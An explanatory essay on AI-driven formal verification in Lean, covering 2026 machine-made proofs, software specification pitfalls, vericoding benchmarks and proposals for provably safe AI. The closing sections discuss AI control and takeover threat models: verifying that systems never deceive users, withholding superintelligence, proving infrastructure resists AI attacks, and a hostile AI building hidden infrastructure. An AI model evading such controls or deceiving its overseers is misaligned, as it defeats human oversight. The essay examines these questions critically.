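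A home computer may also not be enough to check a proof of this size. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reading the statement can take a lot of work too. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those for the 26 exceptional groups.

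### Two forecasts

When Math, Inc. announced Gauss in September 2025, it aimed for the total amount of formal code to grow 100 to 1,000 times within twelve months. The company puts Mathlib at about 2 million lines, so the target was between 200 million and 2 billion lines. The table adds the largest releases of 2026 to Mathlib's 2 million.

| Formal code | Released | Lines (millions) | Running total (millions) | Multiple of Mathlib |
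| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | Starting point | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 13 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Finite simple groups | October 2026 | 43.1 | 58.1 | 29 |
| Stacks Project | November 2026 | 16 | 74.1 | 37 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 17 | 91.1 | 46 |

Growth by September was therefore a little under one order of magnitude. The table leaves out many smaller projects, but they can't make up the difference. Reaching 200 million would have taken another fourteen projects the size of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic called the largest Lean proof ever constructed. The forecast did not come true on time, but it looks better two months later, with the total at nearly half the lower target. Machine-written code is so repetitive, though, that line counts overstate the amount of mathematics. Very little of the growth came from Gauss, whose sphere-packing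 code amounts to a thousandth of the lower target.

Math, Inc.'s other forecast was much more accurate. The company expected "the first wave of breakthroughs" within 18 months, by early 2027. The wave came in 2026, though the breakthroughs were made by other companies' general-purpose models. OpenAI's models disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and in September found a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that blows up. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Math, Inc. had used as an example of a coveted result.

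### The wall that wasn't there

Those models are also a problem for the argument Morph used to introduce verified superintelligence in 2025. Morph called the need for known answers a "fundamental wall" and argued that a formal checker would get models past it.

Evidence against Morph's claimed limit appeared within weeks. In the summer of 2025, four companies claimed gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and two of their systems worked in ordinary prose. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. Avigad reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of them, also in prose. Morph may have been right that this kind of training requires problems with known answers, but models can apply the methods they learn to unsolved problems.

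A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The companies may have used the results of Lean's checks as rewards when they trained these models, and Anthropic's account of the Fermat proof doesn't describe the training. The record does show that Lean was used at different stages in different discoveries. For the unit distance conjecture, it was used afterwards, when a different company formalized the disproof, as Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and fewer than half included Lean code. For about 38 of those that did, the code doesn't state the main theorem. Buzzard's impression in the Xena post is that OpenAI published before the formalizations were complete. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error.

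At Anthropic the two activities overlap more. The company reports that Claude often formalizes a new result while still working on it, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it would a numerical simulation. Anthropic says only that this "seems to help". This checking guides the search, as Han proposed, but it is one of several tools Claude uses, and Claude also reasons at length in prose.

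Lean has mattered most in getting people to accept the results. Alpöge's write-up of the Riemann proof is four pages long, and the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it contains "nonsensical statements" and doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Nobody yet understood the 17 million lines of Lean either, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT had compiled them by noon on the day the paper appeared, and others soon did the same, while the slower Comparator run continued. The same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, proposing a proof of a more general result. Brian Conrad had been checking it for months, but many number theorists were still withholding judgment.

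## From mathematics to software and to AI itself

Han's fourth premise is that the check that works for theorems can also work for software, science and AI itself. The 2026 essay he co-authored, published by Electric Sheep, bases the software part on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming. A proposition corresponds to a type, which describes a kind of data, and a proof of the proposition corresponds to a program that produces data of that type.

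Lean works this way, as two short definitions show:

```
theorem swap_proofs (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

def swap_data (A B : Type) : A × B → B × A :=
  fun p => ⟨p.2, p.1⟩
```

The theorem is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. Its proof takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The function below it does the same with a pair of data, such as a name and a phone number. The second lines of the theorem and the function are identical except for a variable name. The kernel checks both by working out the type of the second line and comparing it with the type declared on the first.

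The essay concludes that verifying proofs and verifying software are "the same skill." This is right for the checker, because "this program never divides by zero" is a mathematical statement, and the kernel can check a proof of it just as it checks a proof about prime numbers.

But the correspondence doesn't make an ordinary program a proof of its own correctness. A program that sorts numbers has the type `List Nat → List Nat`. The matching proposition is only that, given a list of numbers, one can produce a list of numbers. A program that returns any list proves this, even if the list isn't sorted, so somebody still has to state what the program is supposed to do.

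### What a sorting program has to do

Suppose the specification requires only that the output is in order. This program meets it:

```
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem in_order (xs : List Nat) : (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`lazySort` ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The theorem requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it, which is true of a list with no numbers in it, so Lean accepts the proof.

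The specification needs a second condition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input. In Lean this is `(lazySort xs).Perm xs`, and nobody can prove it for `lazySort`, because the empty list isn't a rearrangement of 3, 1, 2. Together the two conditions determine the output, since only one rearrangement of a list of numbers is in order. They don't cover speed. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds the right one satisfies both conditions, but it may have to try about 2.4 quintillion arrangements to sort 20 different numbers.

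Theorems usually have short statements because each makes one claim, in terms that mathematicians have already defined. A software specification often has to cover much more, including how fast the program runs, how it keeps passwords secret and how it recovers from a disk failure. A browser has to display millions of pages, many of which break the official rules, and stop each site from reading the others' data. A bank's software has to follow changing laws and handle disputed payments. The software that runs a power grid has to work with the way real generators and cables behave. Much of what these systems should do isn't written down anywhere, even in English.

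De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, suggests, as a shortcut, using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the simple version together, and the AI then writes an efficient version and proves that the two are equivalent. This works very well for sorting but helps much less with a browser, because nobody can write an obviously correct browser.

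### Who writes the specification

In the essay, Han makes a political case for verification, arguing that "the distribution of verification capacity is the distribution of sovereignty." His model is Galileo's telescope, which let anyone look at Jupiter's moons without the Church's approval. Encryption frees people from one institution but leaves them dependent on whoever wrote the code. If they could check a proof that the code does what it should, they wouldn't have to defer to the programmers.

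This works better for proofs than for specifications. Anyone can run a proof checker, but a person who can't read the specification has to trust whoever wrote or explained it. De Moura adds that the specification of a voting system or a medical device "encodes values, not just logic". Publishing the specification lets outsiders see how somebody defined "correct", but it doesn't settle who gets to define it.

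The investors make the commercial case. Robot argues in its part of the essay that AI writes code faster than people can audit it, so demand for verification will grow with AI's output. Hack VC makes the same argument but concedes that no general rule requires verified software, and calls the hope that such software will become the norm "the central bet".

Robot also calls specification "the real bottleneck" and expects autoformalization to remove it. Hack VC says the product will "infer the spec, prove it correct". But if the AI infers the specification from existing code, it may copy the code's bugs into the specification. For example, it could infer that `lazySort` should always return the empty list, and the code would meet that specification.

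AI does better when it starts from a description of what people want. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. They judged 80 of the human specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems over several runs. That figure relies largely on the AI's own judgment, which the researchers inspected.

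Sosso and colleagues also compared Claude's specifications with the 80 human ones they considered sound. Claude's were valid in 78 cases, but it could prove only 65 equivalent to the human version. In the other 13, the English description allowed more than one defensible reading. Autoformalization can translate a reading into Lean, but only the user knows which one they intended. An AI can at least list the possible readings. When the researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 of the problems, it produced 290 candidates.

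### From seL4 to dollar proofs

Verifying software used to be extremely laborious. In 2009, Gerwin Klein's team finished verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this work AI could do. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs and proofs that the programs met the specifications. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

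| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus checker | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the models had to supply more of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues also suspected that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. If so, skill at proving theorems carried over poorly to programs, and "the same skill" describes the checker better than the prover. Some of the successes that the researchers inspected also had faulty specifications: about 9% had ones that were too weak, and another 15% had ones that were badly translated.

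A year later, AI can prove small programs correct almost routinely. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with expert-reviewed specifications. When VeriContest was released in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code on the first attempt for 92% of the problems, an acceptable specification for 48% and a valid proof for 14%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated all the problems into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The better model probably mattered more than the switch to Lean, because Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs in the original Verus format. The researchers started from the expert-reviewed specifications, so the result doesn't show whether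 AI has improved at writing them.

On harder tests, AI provers still do worse with software than with mathematics. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that solved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Given 30 minutes per statement, it proved only 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements about Rust programs. A 32-bit integer in Rust has an upper limit, unlike whole numbers in mathematics, so a proof has to show that no step of the calculation exceeds it. An AI wrote the statements about Rust, and some of the unproved ones may be false.

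Large companies already use verified code. Amazon runs data-privacy software with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof behind it, and Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in Rust, according to Lean.

### A compression library and a cryptographic protocol

Between February and April 2026, Claude agents working with Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. In the version de Moura describes, the main theorem is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone has the same weakness as the first sorting specification, because a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy it, but the library also passed zlib's existing tests.

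The blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The code did not check a file's stated size, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made it run out of memory and crash.

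The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes of memory. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again from zero, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime allocated only 23 bytes. The program could then write far past the end of that space. Every version of Lean up to that point had the bug, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

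Math, Inc.'s own example of verified infrastructure is FRI, a cryptographic protocol. FRI lets a computer read only a small part of a very long list of numbers and still check that the list is close to the values of a single low-degree polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Garreta, Mohnblatt and Wagner (2025), in *A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI*, call it one of the most widely deployed building blocks of SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation ran correctly.

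Math, Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol* is a security proof of about 2,000 lines. Its final theorem is that, for specific settings, a false claim has less than a 2⁻⁷⁹ chance of passing, or less than one in 6 × 10²³. Gauss wrote all the Lean statements and proofs from a blueprint, with some human scaffolding.

Robot holds the work up as "what sovereign infrastructure actually looks like". However, the theorem covers the protocol, not the programs that run it, so it would remain true even if a programmer left out one of FRI's checks. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, many of the programs in use are written in Rust, so someone has to translate their code into Lean and verify it separately. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes doing this for production cryptographic code.

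Users also have to trust the statements that Gauss wrote. The cryptography company Succinct, which used Claude to formalize its own protocols, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. People had to compare them with the original paper by hand. The effort exposed a technical error in 30 pages of dense mathematics.

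### Superintelligence "aligned by default"

Math, Inc. predicts in a single sentence of its vision page that AI will draft verifiable code for complex systems, and that this will provide "scaffolding for verified AI agents and ultimately superintelligence aligned by default". The company doesn't argue for the last step. It promises that every solution will be verified against a formal specification and validated against "informal task constraints". The validation has to account for human wishes, which requires the kind of informal judgment that Han wanted to stop relying on.

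"Verified AI" could refer to proofs about the programs an AI writes, about the AI's own neural network, or about what happens in the physical world. The evidence from lean-zip and VeriContest concerns only the programs.

A neural network is a huge collection of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down the algorithm it follows. People can state and prove theorems about those numbers, but nobody knows how to express "this system never deceives its users" as one. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacle is fundamental, and reports that even a simplified form of checking a system's meaning is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Steve Omohundro answers such arguments by saying that engineers need to verify only the systems they design to be verifiable, not every possible system. Developers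 haven't designed today's large language models to be verifiable.

Proofs about the physical world depend on a model of it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) uses the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but couldn't prove that the rover would land safely or that a short circuit wouldn't disable the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

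The same problem affects the "disease cures" that Math, Inc. promises. To prove that a new virus or drug is harmless, researchers would need an accurate model of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Even a perfect model wouldn't settle what counts as harm. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and nothing in the image reveals this. There is also no accepted formal specification of human interests, and simple attempts fail in the same way as the sorting example. A world with no people satisfies "nobody is in pain", just as an empty list counts as sorted.

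One critic replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the advocates of provable safety make. Some of their proposals are narrower, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens, rather than that it can never cause harm. This avoids the need to define harm, but it offers no protection against other pathogens.

The strongest reply is to avoid deploying the superintelligence at all. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes using powerful networks only to discover knowledge and algorithms, which they would then turn into ordinary programs with proofs. Tegmark argues that if a scientist invents a better way to steer a rocket, people ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls. An earlier talk of the same title describes a small demonstration. A network had learned to add numbers, an automatic tool extracted its method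 as a Python program, and a proof in Dafny established that the method works for all numbers.

This makes proofs about the network unnecessary, because the network is never deployed. People also need to specify only one program at a time. But the rocket still needs a model of the physical world, as the Mars lander did. The plan also relies on Tegmark's conjecture that the share of a network's knowledge that can become code grows with its intelligence. Addition is a very easy case. The plan also doesn't support Math, Inc.'s claim, because it keeps people safe by withholding the superintelligence rather than aligning it.

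Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software from AI but argues that using it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that a proof can show that a program behaves as intended, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

Omohundro, who replied in the same discussion, puts more weight on defense. He wants proofs that infrastructure can withstand AI attacks, including proofs about the hardware that AI runs on, so that people can limit how much computing power a system gets. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He wrote that his designs for a safe future "require that all AIs operate under a single proven infrastructure", and that the period before then is the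 riskiest.
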